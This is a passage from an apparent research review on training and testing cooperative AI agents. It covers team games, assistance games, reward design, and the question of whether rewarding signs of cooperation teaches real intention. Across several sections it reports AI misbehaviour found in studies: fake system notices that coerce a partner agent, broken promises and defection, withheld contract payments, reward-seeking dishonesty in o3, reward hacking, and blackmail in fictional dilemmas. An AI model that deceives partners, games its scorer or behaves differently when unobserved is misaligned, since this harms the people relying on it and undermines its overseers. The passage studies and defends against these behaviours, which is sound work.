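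3. They trained Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, to imitate the rest.

They then tested teams in three scenarios not used in training. In a "muted" version, the seeds could announce their vote but not argue for it.

| Seeds in a team of five | Rounds with cooperation | Rounds with cooperation, seeds muted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.8% | – |
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 2 | 82% | 44% |
| 3 | 89% | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |

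The arguments account for much of the effect, since cooperation fell sharply without them. The training data also mattered. Five agents trained instead on general reasoning problems cooperated in 31% of rounds, compared with 95.6% for five seeds. But a seed can argue just as effectively for defection. When Hsing and colleagues trained a seed to promote it and put that seed in a team of Llama models, cooperation fell from 62% to 13%.

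The new environment was Sugarscape, a simulation in which 100 agents move around a grid and must trade sugar and spice to survive. When all 100 agents had the cooperative training, 91.5% of their encounters ended in a completed trade, compared with 21.6% for untrained agents. Both groups had prompts to exploit others, so the trained agents seem to have learned a habit of cooperating that outweighed the instruction.

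Cooperation spread much less in Sugarscape, where agents talk in pairs and a seed cannot address a whole group. Without seeds, untrained agents with neutral prompts completed 34.8% of possible trades with each other. With seeds making up 20%, 40% and 50% of the population, the rates were 34.5%, 30.2% and 38.2%. Only the population with 50% seeds showed a clear benefit late in the simulation.

In the team game, some of the seeds' influence lasted after they were removed. Once a team was cooperating in every round, Hsing and colleagues replaced three seeds with untrained agents, and the new team still cooperated in 82.5% of rounds. However, the agents could see the results of earlier rounds, so they may have just continued what had worked.

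Because the training data excluded retaliation, the seeds learned to cooperate whatever the other side did. A greedy partner could exploit them, as greedy agents exploited the cooperative agents in Trust-and-Split. According to an appendix, the main experiments used an opponent that always defects, but some of the reported payoffs would be impossible if every test had used it. Against such an opponent, each round of cooperation loses a team at least 3 points.

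### What would have happened otherwise

A trace shows what the partner did and how the other participant responded, but not how that participant would have responded if the partner had acted differently. Suppose that in 100 recorded handovers the partner always called for an onion and always had an empty pot. An agent that responds only to calls and an agent that responds only to the empty pot both fit these records perfectly, so their imitation losses are equal. The two agents would act differently when a partner is too busy to call, or calls when its pot is already full, but the records include no such case.

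More traces help only if they happen to distinguish the two explanations. With a live partner, a trainer can do this deliberately by having the partner stay silent beside an empty pot and rewarding the agent if it brings an onion anyway. A live partner also lets the agent practice recovering from its own mistakes. An imitator that puts an onion in the wrong place may be in a situation that none of the recorded cooks faced, whereas a live partner will react to the mistake and give the agent a chance to correct it.

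### Learning when to accept a suggestion

*Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2025) builds a contrast of this kind into the training of language models that receive suggestions. In one of its tasks, a group sees four cards showing U, S, 8 and 9, and must decide which to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is U and 9, because an odd number behind the U or a vowel behind the 9 would break the rule. Suppose the agent plans to turn over only U, and its partner suggests adding 8. Nothing behind the 8 could break the rule, so an agent that accepts every suggestion would make a mistake. If the partner suggested adding 9 instead, an agent that rejects every suggestion would miss good advice.

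Their method is called the Interruptible Collaborative Roleplayer, or ICR. The agent responds to a suggestion as usual. The algorithm then calculates how likely the same response would have been with an added warning, which states that the suggestion will definitely not improve the agent's performance. Training maximises

task reward − λ₁ · KL(agent, reference model) − λ₂ · KL(agent, agent with the warning)

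KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero if they are the same. The reference model imitates dialogues in which GPT-4o played both the agent and its partner. Staying close to this model keeps the agent's responses sensible. λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

Suppose that after the suggestion the agent chooses card 8 with probability 0.6 and card 9 with probability 0.4, and that with the warning it would choose 8 with probability 0.1 and 9 with probability 0.9. The divergence is

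0.6 ln(0.6 / 0.1) + 0.4 ln(0.4 / 0.9) ≈ 0.75

With λ₂ at 0.2, the best value in Nath and Krishnaswamy's tests, the penalty is 0.15. It would be just as large if the partner had suggested 9 and moved the agent towards 9 by the same amount. The task reward separates good suggestions from bad ones. In the simplest version of the card task, it adds 1 for supporting a card that belongs in the answer and subtracts 1 for supporting one that doesn't, so the agent learns to follow a suggestion when the gain in reward exceeds the penalty. With λ₂ at 1.0, the agent became too rigid, and at 0.01 it did not learn to tell good suggestions from bad.

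Nath and Krishnaswamy did not reward agents for common ground, the set of statements the participants agree on. In early trials, rewarding consensus often made the agents' answers less correct. Nath and Krishnaswamy expected common ground to grow anyway if agents accepted good suggestions and questioned bad ones.

Agents built on Llama-3-8B were tested in 100 conversations for each of two tasks, with GPT-4o making the suggestions. In the Weights Task, the participants work out the weights of several blocks. The score combines how many of 37 possible statements they agree on with how many of those are correct.

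| Training | Weights Task score | Card task accuracy | New kinds of solution in the card task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of GPT-4o | 5.97 | 0.71 | −0.13 |
| Preferences between pairs of responses (DPO) | 9.56 | 0.82 | 2.80 |
| Reinforcement learning without the warning (PPO) | 7.37 | 0.81 | 2.94 |
| ICR | 14.06 | 0.88 | 3.35 |

Imitation did worst, although GPT-4o itself scored 15.23 on the Weights Task when it played both roles in a smaller test. The penalty seems to be what made ICR effective, since an agent that saw the warning in half of its training prompts but had no penalty scored only 8.34. The last column counts the kinds of solution that nobody had proposed at the start but that came up during the conversation, so it measures variety more than agreement, although Nath and Krishnaswamy treat it as a measure of common ground.

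Nath and Krishnaswamy also hoped that ICR would prepare agents for unfamiliar partners, but the evidence for this is thin. In 50 further conversations, an untrained Llama-3-8B model made the suggestions instead of GPT-4o, and the ICR agents scored 8.45 on the Weights Task. When the agents could not see GPT-4o's suggestions at all, they scored 7.23. GPT-4o's suggestions therefore raised the score by nearly 7 points, and Llama's by about 1. Llama's advice was probably worse, which would explain some of the drop. None of the rival methods was tested with Llama as the partner, so we can't tell whether ICR prepared agents better than they would have. Nath and Krishnaswamy list tests with human suggestions as future work.

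The warning also creates a contrast indirectly, because it changes what the agent reads about a suggestion but not the suggestion itself. A more direct method would repeat the same conversation with a good suggestion and then with a bad one.

### Assistance games

A partner's actions can also tell an agent what the goal is. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. At each step the reward is

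R(s, a(person), a(assistant); θ)

where s is the state of the task, the two a's are the actions, and θ describes the goal. The assistant sees the state and everything both of them have done, but never θ. It can do well only by working out what its partner wants, so it has a reason to watch, to ask, and to hold back while it is unsure.

In an early example, *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained two networks together on a small grid of lemons and plums. Only one network, the principal, knew which fruit to collect. Both earned a point for each correct fruit and lost a point for each wrong one. The other network, the assistant, learned to watch which fruit the principal took and then collect the same kind. In another version, each network could see only the neighbouring squares, and half the time the assistant already knew which fruit to collect.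 When it didn't know, it learned to ask by moving into the principal's view. The principal answered by stepping closer to an object if the assistant should collect it.

Ten people then took the principal's place. They averaged 4.2 points with the assistant and 3.8 alone, while the trained principal averaged 4.6 with the assistant. In 12% of the games with people, the assistant collected only the wrong fruit. Without those games, the average for people with the assistant rose to 4.7. Woodward and colleagues conclude that the assistant coordinated with people as well as it did with its training partner, but sometimes misinterpreted what people wanted because it had adapted to that partner's signals. The comparison is a little generous because it excludes the worst games only for people.

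Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, scaled the idea up from two possible goals to more than 10⁴⁰⁰. Their assistant helps to build a house in a version of Minecraft, and θ is the finished house, block by block. A correct change to a block earns 1 and an incorrect change costs 1. If the assistant thinks that a block belongs in a certain place with probability p, placing it earns on average

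p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

It should therefore act only when p is above one half. Digging out the foundation requires little knowledge of the design, so the assistant can start early. It has to wait to add decorations until what the person has built shows more of the design.

Ordinary reinforcement learning failed here for much the same reason as with the idle cook. The reward depended partly on what the person did, and the assistant's first attempts were mostly wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates the two things that the assistant has to learn. A network predicts the person's next actions and the reward for possible moves, and a search program uses these predictions to plan ahead. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants with a simulated person on houses that the training had not included:

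| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of ordinary reinforcement learning | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. It could also learn from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. An assistant trained by imitation could learn this only if the traces included such mistakes being corrected.

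Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games also remove a reason to deceive people. An assistant trained on people's approval can earn more reward by making its work look better than it is, whereas in an assistance game the reward depends on the goal itself. This works only if the assistant's model of people is good enough to infer the goal from what they do. A player who changes their mind about the house would also violate the assumption that the goal θ stays fixed during an episode.

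### Scoring a reply by the conversation that follows

Users often ask a language model for help without spelling out their goal. *CollabLLM* (2025) introduces a method for training a model to uncover that goal. For each reply to be scored, a second language model plays the user and continues the conversation from there. The score estimates how much the reply contributes to the conversation in the long run.

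Suppose a user asks for an article on volcanoes and doesn't mention that it is for young children. If the assistant writes a draft immediately, the simulated user has to ask for a rewrite, and the conversations that follow score 0.6 on average. If the assistant first asks who will read the article, they average 0.8. Training will then favour the question, even though the draft may look like the better reply on its own. C3 also continues from alternative messages, but the rest of its team consists of the agents that will actually do the work. Here the scores are only as reliable as the simulated user's resemblance to a real one.

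On three tasks, including writing documents, *CollabLLM* reports 18.5% higher task performance than its baselines on average, and 46.3% better interactivity according to language-model judges. In a study with 201 people, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and the time they spent fell by 10.4%. The human results are more convincing because they show that what the model learned with simulated users was useful to real people. They also suggest that, on average, the model's extra questions saved people more time than they took to answer.

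### Choosing the partners

An agent adapts to the peculiarities of the partners it trains with. Copies of the agent are the easiest partners to supply, but they can develop private conventions. In one of Woodward and colleagues' experiments, the assistant and principal networks tended to make the same first move, but its direction varied between training runs, so an assistant from one run was a poorer match for a principal from another. They suggested training the assistant with a population of principals but did not test this.

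Training with a varied population of partners helps only if the partners differ in ways that matter for cooperation, and the Overcooked agents' training partners probably didn't differ in those ways. If some partners need help and others refuse it, an agent can't succeed by always helping or by never helping.

Simulated people offer more humanlike practice, but they may answer every question immediately and never lose patience, so an agent that trains with them could learn to ask more questions than a busy person will tolerate. Simulated people may also be too consistent. If they always build the walls before the roof, the agent may misread someone who starts with the roof.

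Real people bring needs and changes of mind that no designer thought of. Training with them is expensive, so an agent will meet only a few and may adapt to the habits of those few. People may also make up for what the agent fails to do, and then a reward for the team's result gives the agent little reason to improve.

| Training partner | Main advantage | What the agent may overlearn | How to counter it |
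|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the agent | Unlimited practice at low cost | Private signals and fixed routines | Mix agents from separate training runs |
| A varied population | Several styles of play | Habits that all the members share | Add partners who need help, refuse it or stop when ignored |
| Simulated people | Humanlike practice in large amounts | The simulator's patience, clarity and consistency | Vary these traits, and compare the simulator's replies with real ones |
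| People | Real needs and real misunderstandings | The habits of a few volunteers, and reliance on them to fix mistakes | Recruit widely, and score the agent's own contribution as well as the result |

Since the four kinds of partner have different weaknesses, it makes sense to use them in sequence. Copies of the agent can teach it the basic moves without taking up people's time, and varied or simulated partners can then teach it to adapt those moves to what its partner does. Training with people is expensive, so it is best saved for late in training, when the agent's remaining mistakes are more likely to come from misjudging people than from misunderstanding the task.

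## Whether rewarding signs of cooperation teaches the intention

A cook can earn a reward for the soup, for handing over an onion, for the message that went with it, or for doing what a recorded cook did. In none of these cases does the trainer score the cook's commitment to its partner. A sceptic could argue that such training only teaches an agent to look cooperative:

1. Every training signal scores something that the trainer can observe.
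2. An agent can produce what the trainer observes without having the intention.
3. Training favours whatever produces it most easily.
4. Richer signals may therefore teach an agent better signs of cooperation and nothing more.

Trainers can score only what they observe. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) treats training as a process of selection, and its model represents rewards only by how often each action earns one in each situation, regardless of who judges the action or why. This covers intent labels too, because the labeller relies on the agent's conduct or self-report. But parents and teachers also see only what children say and do, and few people conclude that children never come to mean it. The argument depends more on the other two premises.

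### Signs without the intention

Any single sign of cooperation, such as passing objects, is easy to produce without intending to cooperate. *NestRL* (2026), which trains agents for Overcooked, gives all agents 0.5 points whenever one of them interacts with an object and 1 point whenever a recipe progresses. A soup that took 40 moves, including 12 interactions and five recipe steps, would earn 6 + 5 = 11 points. If picking up and putting down both count as interactions, two cooks who spent those 40 moves passing one onion back and forth would earn 20. The cooks would therefore earn more by never cooking, unless the reward for serving soup made up the difference.

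The measure that Biswas and colleagues use would give these cooks no reward, because the onion keeps coming back and never reaches a soup. The cooks could still earn reward by passing every onion across the counter once, even when the receiver is no nearer to the pot. A trainer can prevent this by rewarding only handovers that shorten the onion's journey. In the logs, this gaming shows up as more handovers per soup with no time saved.

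Rewarding messages that change what the partner does may lead agents to invent facts. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents shared a computer cluster run by Slurm, a program that schedules jobs. Slurm prevented agents from touching each other's jobs, but some sent their partner fake system notices. One told the partner to cancel its own jobs immediately or risk having its account suspended. If the partner obeyed, this message would earn the full reward for influence.

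The safeguard is to reward only statements that the speaker had grounds to make, as CoSIR does in its artificial task. In a real task, a trainer can check claims about a shared system against that system's records. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* detects such interference from the commands, jobs and messages in the logs, without a judge. A false notice would appear in those logs as another agent's warning with no matching event in the scheduler.

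Promises are even easier to produce. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), a Claude agent proposed that both players choose the cooperative option, then defected while its partner cooperated. A judge that read only the messages might have given the proposal a high mark. A trainer can guard against this by rewarding only the promises an agent keeps, but the result depends on how the trainer counts them.

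*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) shows how a high average compliance rate can hide frequent breaches of contract. Its agents act as customers and suppliers under a contract. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol complied in 83% of turns but broke the contract unilaterally in 90% of games, typically by withholding the final payment once it had all the goods. An agent that keeps five promises out of six and always breaks the last one would also average 83%. The trainer should therefore reward completed agreements and check the logs for promises broken once the partner has nothing left to offer. The contracts do not seem to have been too difficult, since agents remained just as non-compliant when the chance of being able to satisfy the terms rose from 55% to 95%.

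An agent can also keep its word by promising little. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), Grok had a deception rate of 0.9%, but it cooperated only 16% of the time when it played without a manager or messages. A reward for honesty alone would give Grok a nearly perfect score. Qwen made 143 explicit promises and broke 13.3% of them, or about 19. A trainer needs to know what each agent contributed as well as whether it did what it said.

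A kept promise is also weak evidence of an intention to cooperate if the agent would have gained nothing by breaking it. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) addresses this by using games with known payoffs and listing every opportunity to break an announcement and who would benefit. A trainer who logs the same information can look separately at the promises the agent would have gained by breaking.

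*Empty Commitments* (2026) distinguishes promises that an agent could never have kept from feasible promises that it later breaks. For example, an agent may offer to check on its partner's work tomorrow when it has no way to act after the session ends. Comparing the offer with the agent's list of tools would show that it is impossible. A penalty might teach the agent to stop making such offers, but it would not show whether the agent was committed to keeping its promises.

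### What training favours

Several signs together are harder to produce without the intention, but a trainer still needs to know which way of producing them training will favour. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If each action always shows the same amount of a trait, one training update changes the trait's average level by

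ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is the amount of the trait in an action, and ω is the factor by which the update changes that action's probability. Cov is their covariance, which is positive if the update tends to make actions with the trait more likely.

Suppose that in 20 rounds out of 100 a cook looks for its partner and puts the onion beside the partner. In the other 80, it puts the onion on the third tile of the counter without looking. If the partner always stands by the third tile, both methods work every time and all the rounds earn the same reward. The covariance between looking and reward is therefore zero, and the cook keeps looking in 20% of rounds.

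If the partner instead stands somewhere else half the time, looking still works in all 20 rounds, but the fixed habit works in only 40 of the 80. If the update makes successful rounds 1.2 times as likely, it must make the other rounds 0.7 times as likely for the probabilities to add up to 1. Training then makes the cook look for its partner more often, in 0.2 × 1.2 = 24% of rounds, even though the reward is only for onions that arrive.

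Variety therefore helps when it makes the habit fail. Repainting the kitchen would not make it fail, so the covariance would stay at zero. The equation also shows why a reward cannot strengthen something the agent never does. Soubki and colleagues confirmed this in a simple simulation.

The same process can favour a shortcut. Soubki and colleagues trained a very small Qwen model on arithmetic questions with four answer options, each accompanied by a hint from another person, and rewarded it only for correct answers. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the models followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. They learned this easier method even though following hints that are right half the time earns only half the reward available from doing the arithmetic, perhaps because the model was too small to learn the arithmetic in 100 updates.

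The sceptic is therefore right that training favours the easiest method, but which method is easiest depends on the range of situations. With four counters, five ingredients and three kinds of partner, there are 60 combinations. A cook with fixed habits may need a different habit for each, whereas "bring the partner what it lacks" covers them all. The count is only a rough guide, because a network doesn't store its behaviour as a list of rules. But if the situations are varied enough, a real disposition to support the partner may be the easiest way to produce all the signs. In that case, the sceptic's premise would support rewarding signs.

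A disposition to please whoever does the scoring is just as general, which weakens this reply. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this disposition reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. As long as the scorer rewards real help, an agent that wants a high score scores as well as one that wants to help, so more training situations of the same kind cannot distinguish between them.

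Højmark and colleagues separated them by changing what a model believed about its scorer. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from an early and a late stage of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the scorer rewarded finishing the task and company leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They then gave each model a coding task it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

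| Version of o3 | Promise broken if the scorer rewards finishing | Promise broken if the scorer rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended largely on what it thought would earn a reward, and this dependence had grown during training. The 9% alone could therefore give the false impression that it was firmly committed to its promises.

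Reinforcement learning may not always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried but failed to replicate the finding with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. This was a single course project with a different model, so it doesn't overturn the original result, but it is a reason not to assume that every trained agent becomes a reward-seeker.

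Varied situations can rule out many fixed habits. But to tell whether an agent is committed to its partner or is trying to please the scorer, a trainer also needs situations in which the scorer is absent or wrong.

### Rewards and helping in young children

Psychologists have a related worry, that a reward for helping may weaken an existing motive to help. In *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) studied 36 children. An adult at a desk dropped something, such as a pen, and reached for it without success. The child could pick it up and hand it back. Children were randomly assigned to one of three responses:

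- *Reward.* The adult said "For this, you get a cube" and gave the child a cube that made a pleasant jingling sound when dropped into a toy.
- *Praise.* The adult thanked the child and said that the help was really nice.
- *Neutral.* The adult took the object and carried on.

After helping five times, each child had nine more chances to help, now with no reward or praise. To help, the child usually had to leave an attractive musical toy. The 12 children in the neutral group helped in 89% of these trials, the 12 who had received praise in 81%, and the 12 who had received cubes as a reward in 53%. The reward group helped significantly less than either of the other groups. Only two children stopped helping altogether, both from the reward group.

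Warneken and Tomasello conclude that the cubes undermined a motive the children already had. The children may have come to see helping as a way to get cubes. But they may also have been disappointed when the cubes stopped, and a test given right afterwards cannot rule that out.

Later evidence is mixed. Ulber and colleagues, in *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing* (2016), found a similar effect on sharing in children about three years old. *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas* (2024), a replication with four-year-olds, reports that no rewarded child stopped helping. Only two children stopped helping in the original study, so this result doesn't show whether the rewarded children helped less often.

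*Preschoolers' Helping Motivations* also describes an experiment by Guttmann and colleagues, in which more four- and five-year-olds helped when they expected a reward. The two findings are compatible because Guttmann and colleagues studied helping while a reward was on offer, whereas Warneken and Tomasello studied it after the rewards ended.

Trained networks may not behave like these children. Warneken and Tomasello expect rewards to undermine the motivation to help only where it is already high, and say that rewards might be useful where it is low. A network that starts with random weights has no such motivation to undermine. A language model may be closer to the children, since it begins with habits learned from human writing.

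The explanation for the children's behaviour also involves how they understood their own reasons for helping. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more likely without requiring the network to form any view of its own reasons. The children could also keep learning throughout the nine trials, whereas developers usually fix an agent's weights after training, so ending the rewards doesn't by itself weaken what the agent has learned.

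The most useful part of the comparison may be that the adult told the child why the reward came, by saying "For this, you get a cube." A language model's training prompt can give a similar explanation, and experiments show that its wording affects what the model learns.

### How a prompt changes what the reward teaches

When a trainer cannot fix a reward that sometimes reinforces bad behaviour, one remedy is inoculation prompting. The trainer asks for the bad behaviour in the training prompt and removes the request after training. The model still gets the same reward for the behaviour, but learns it less as a general habit.

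*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) suggests a reason. If the request already makes the model behave badly, training has less to change than if the model had to learn to behave that badly without being asked. The paper therefore recommends that developers test different prompts before training and use those that bring out the unwanted behaviour most strongly.

The method has limits. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that inoculation prompts often failed to bring out the behaviour in the first place, possibly because the models refused harmful requests. Tan and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on insecure computer code under a prompt that described a malicious assistant. The models then rarely misbehaved with ordinary prompts, but the misbehaviour was easy to bring back. The prompt "You are evil" made them misbehave in many ways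 besides writing insecure code, and even "You write secure code" had this effect to some degree.

Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, is a more serious example. Reward hacking means earning a reward by cheating, for instance by fooling a code test. Højmark and colleagues summarise this and related work as showing that training on open cheating made models misbehave in unrelated situations, and that inoculation prompting partly prevented this. They suggest that such models learn to treat the scorer's approval as a goal separate from doing the task properly. When the prompt permits the cheating, earning the reward no longer conflicts with doing what the trainer asked.

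No study described here applied this method to cooperation, but a trainer might use it to handle a faulty bonus. If the bonus sometimes rewards needless handovers, the prompt could say that the exercise is to pass onions as often as possible. The agent might then make fewer needless handovers once the exercise was over.

By the same reasoning, if every training prompt says "help your partner", the agent may learn to help when told to and be less likely to help when nobody asks. Wichers and colleagues discuss the corresponding problem of suppressing a desired trait along with an unwanted one. A trainer could reduce this risk by leaving the instruction out of many episodes.

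Telling agents how their work will be scored can also change their behaviour without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), agents wrote code for a task with one faulty test and were told not to write code just to pass that test. When working alone, 7% of agents broke this rule, compared with 33% in the first round of teamwork. The team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 out of 68 (44%) cheated, which suggests that the sentence, rather than teamwork, encouraged the cheating. A trainer who tells agents how cooperation earns points may likewise lead them to focus on the points instead of their partner.

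### Training with reasons as well as behaviour

Examples that include reasons may carry over to new situations better than examples of good behaviour alone. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Teaching Claude Why* by giving Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fictional dilemmas in which it could reach its goal by doing something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer. Before this training, the model acted this way 22% of the time.

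Training the model to imitate about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted similar temptations only reduced the rate to 15%. When the assistant in the examples was also more likely to discuss its values and explain its choice, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, worked just as well. It also led to better behaviour on a separate assessment than the examples that closely resembled the test.

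These results don't isolate the effect of reasons. The model that wrote the better examples was given different instructions, and those examples may have been better in other ways. For the advice examples, a final rewrite to match Anthropic's written principles mattered most, and without it the rate was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues also tested ethical dilemmas, so we don't know whether the method would help an agent cooperate. In the kitchen, a trainer could compare recordings of handovers alone with recordings in which the cook also says that the partner's pot is empty and its own is full.

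Learning from examples that include reasons is different from being rewarded for stating good reasons. Suppose a judge reads an agent's private reasoning and gives it a point for each mention of its partner's needs. The agent earns that point whether it hands over the onion or keeps it. Training can therefore teach the agent to write about its partner's needs without acting on them, and the trainer then loses one way to detect bad intentions.

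OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes guidelines for this stage of training. One is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. However, graders did see the reasoning in some of the training for recent OpenAI models, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, which mostly agrees with OpenAI's own analysis of the consequences.

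### Varying and withholding the signal

Rewarding signs of cooperation is more likely to teach the intention if the trainer varies what the signal rewards and where. For example, the partner might need onions in one round, a clear path in another and nothing in a third. The trainer can also rotate the scoring rules and judges, so that an agent gains less from learning to satisfy any one of them.

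Another is to withhold the signal in some episodes. Suppose that a handover costs the agent 0.2 points in lost soups and earns a bonus of 0.3. If the bonus applies in a share q of episodes and the agent cannot tell which, a handover gains it on average

0.3q − 0.2

The agent gains 0.1 by helping if the trainer gives the bonus in every episode, but loses 0.05 on average if the trainer gives it in only half of them. Training will then favour keeping the onion, and the trainer would have to raise the bonus above 0.4 to restore the incentive.

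Withholding the bonus works only if scored rounds look the same as unscored ones. If scored rounds have an extra line in the prompt, the agent can learn to help only when it sees that line, and it would then help more often in scored rounds. Equal rates are a good sign, but a reward-seeking agent that cannot tell the rounds apart would also help equally often in both. Tests that distinguish between motives therefore need situations where the agent has reason to believe that helping will earn it nothing.

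The trainer should also keep some measures out of training. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on cases resembling their test reduced bad behaviour on the test but did not improve scores on held-out measures, so the test became a poor guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere. In the kitchen, a trainer might reward handovers and promises the agent can keep, but never score whether it warns its partner before leaving. If warnings become more common anyway, the agent has probably learned something broader than the rewarded acts.

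A held-out measure can still influence training. If a trainer produces ten agents and keeps the one that gives the most warnings, the trainer has selected for warnings. It is safer to choose the agent by other measures and count its warnings only once the choice is final.

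## Testing whether the agent learned to cooperate on purpose

Once a trainer has chosen a final agent, the next step is to test whether it still cooperates under conditions that differ from training. This is necessary because three kinds of agent may have looked the same during training: one that intends to cooperate, a mimic that repeats rewarded actions without keeping track of its partner, and a purely instrumental cooperator that keeps track of its partner but helps only while that raises its own return.

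The tester should first confirm that the agent can help, for instance by automating requests as Yadav and colleagues did, so that inability isn't mistaken for a lack of intention. The agent's weights should also stay fixed, because an agent that learns from new rewards during a test is no longer the one the trainer chose. The tester then makes six changes, one at a time, and compares each changed round with an unchanged one.

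| Change | Agent with a cooperative intention | Mimic | Purely instrumental cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Remove the training signal:* handovers no longer earn a bonus | Keeps supplying its partner | Keeps supplying its partner out of habit | Stops, unless helping still pays in some other way |
| *Change the partner:* the new one uses a different stove | Watches, then takes the onions to the new stove | Puts onions where the old partner wanted them | Adjusts if helping still pays |
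| *Make cooperation optional:* both cooks can reach everything | Hands over onions when this helps the team | Hands them over even when it wastes time | Hands them over only when this raises its own return |
| *Open a solo shortcut:* a free pot lets the agent earn more alone | Stays with the joint plan, or agrees on a new one first | Never notices the pot | Takes the pot without warning |
| *Let the partner fail:* a blocked path keeps it from the onions | Clears the path, or warns its partner before giving up | Carries on with its own part | Clears the path only if that pays |
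| *Oppose the rewards:* each soup the partner serves costs the agent a point | Keeps helping if it values the partner's success in itself, and otherwise warns before it stops | Carries on as before | Stops |

No single change separates all three agents. A mimic acts like a committed cooperator when the bonus disappears, but fails to follow its partner to another stove. An instrumental cooperator can follow the partner there, but leaves when the solo shortcut opens.

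Removing the bonus tests an agent's motives only if the agent can tell that the bonus is gone. A language model can be told that nobody will score its handovers, but a small network that never receives its rewards as input will act the same way either way. Putting the rewards in conflict has the same limitation, unless the network was trained in games that showed each player's payoffs.

Setting the partners' rewards against each other also removes their shared goal. An agent that shared an intention with its partner in Bratman's sense could then reasonably stop cooperating, provided it gave a warning. This change therefore tests whether the agent values cooperation for its own sake, which is a stricter standard than commitment to a joint goal.

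*SODE* (Jung, Oh et al., 2026) varied the partners that five small open models faced in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, cooperated on average 29 percentage points more often with generous partners than with exploitative ones. Two instruction-following models cooperated slightly less often with the generous partners. After a partner had exploited them, the instruction-following models cooperated 7 points more often than after mutual cooperation, while the reasoning models cooperated 49 points less often. Jung and colleagues call the instruction-following models' behaviour passive compliance, and it resembles the mimic's. The reasoning models' sharp reaction doesn't establish commitment, since tit-for-tat would react the same way. A test for commitment would need a partner that fails through no fault of its own.

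### Why generosity has several explanations

Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, set out a method for working out why a model cooperates. They start with a causal diagram, which in simplified form has three paths from a model's situation to its choice:

- payoffs → direct benefits → the model's own utility → choice
- payoffs and beliefs about the partner → instrumental benefits → the model's own utility → choice
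- payoffs and beliefs about the partner → regard for the partner → choice

Utility measures how well an outcome serves the model's aims. Direct benefits include extra credits for the model. Instrumental benefits come through the partner, which might return a favour or spend its resources on a goal the model shares. Regard for the partner is the value the model places on the partner's success as an end in itself.

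Suppose a model gives up 10 credits so that its partner receives 40. This looks like concern for the partner. But if the partner will spend the credits on a goal they share, the model has given up 10 credits' worth of progress towards its own goal and gained 40. It might also expect the partner to repay the favour. The choice alone can't separate these motives from regard for the partner, because the payoffs affect all of them. Perrault and Wilder therefore propose four experimental designs, each of which depends on an assumption:

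| What the researcher changes | Assumption | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Whether cooperation can pay off later, for example by making choices visible to future partners | The model values its partner's success just as much as before | If behaviour changes, instrumental reasoning plays a part |
| The kind of reward, for example by offering the partner tasks it prefers instead of credits | A preferred task has little further use to anyone | Help in a single encounter is stronger evidence of regard for the partner than a gift of credits |
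| The partner's description, without changing how useful the partner is | Both partners really are equally useful to the model | If behaviour changes, regard for the partner plays a part. If it doesn't, nothing follows, because the model may value both partners equally |
| The partner's description, in a way that changes how useful the partner is | A change in instrumental value does not exactly cancel a change in regard | If behaviour stays the same, that is evidence against instrumental reasoning. If it changes, either motive could be responsible |

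Perrault and Wilder recommend combining several designs, since any of these assumptions may be false. Equal usefulness is especially hard to guarantee, because a model may infer more from a description than the researcher intended.

### What three models did

Perrault and Wilder applied the designs to three models from 2026 in a fictional environment. Each model has a balance of credits and pays 10 per round for upkeep. If its balance falls below zero, it shuts down permanently. The model must choose between two packages of tasks, each of which sets the credits or the work for that model and for another model.

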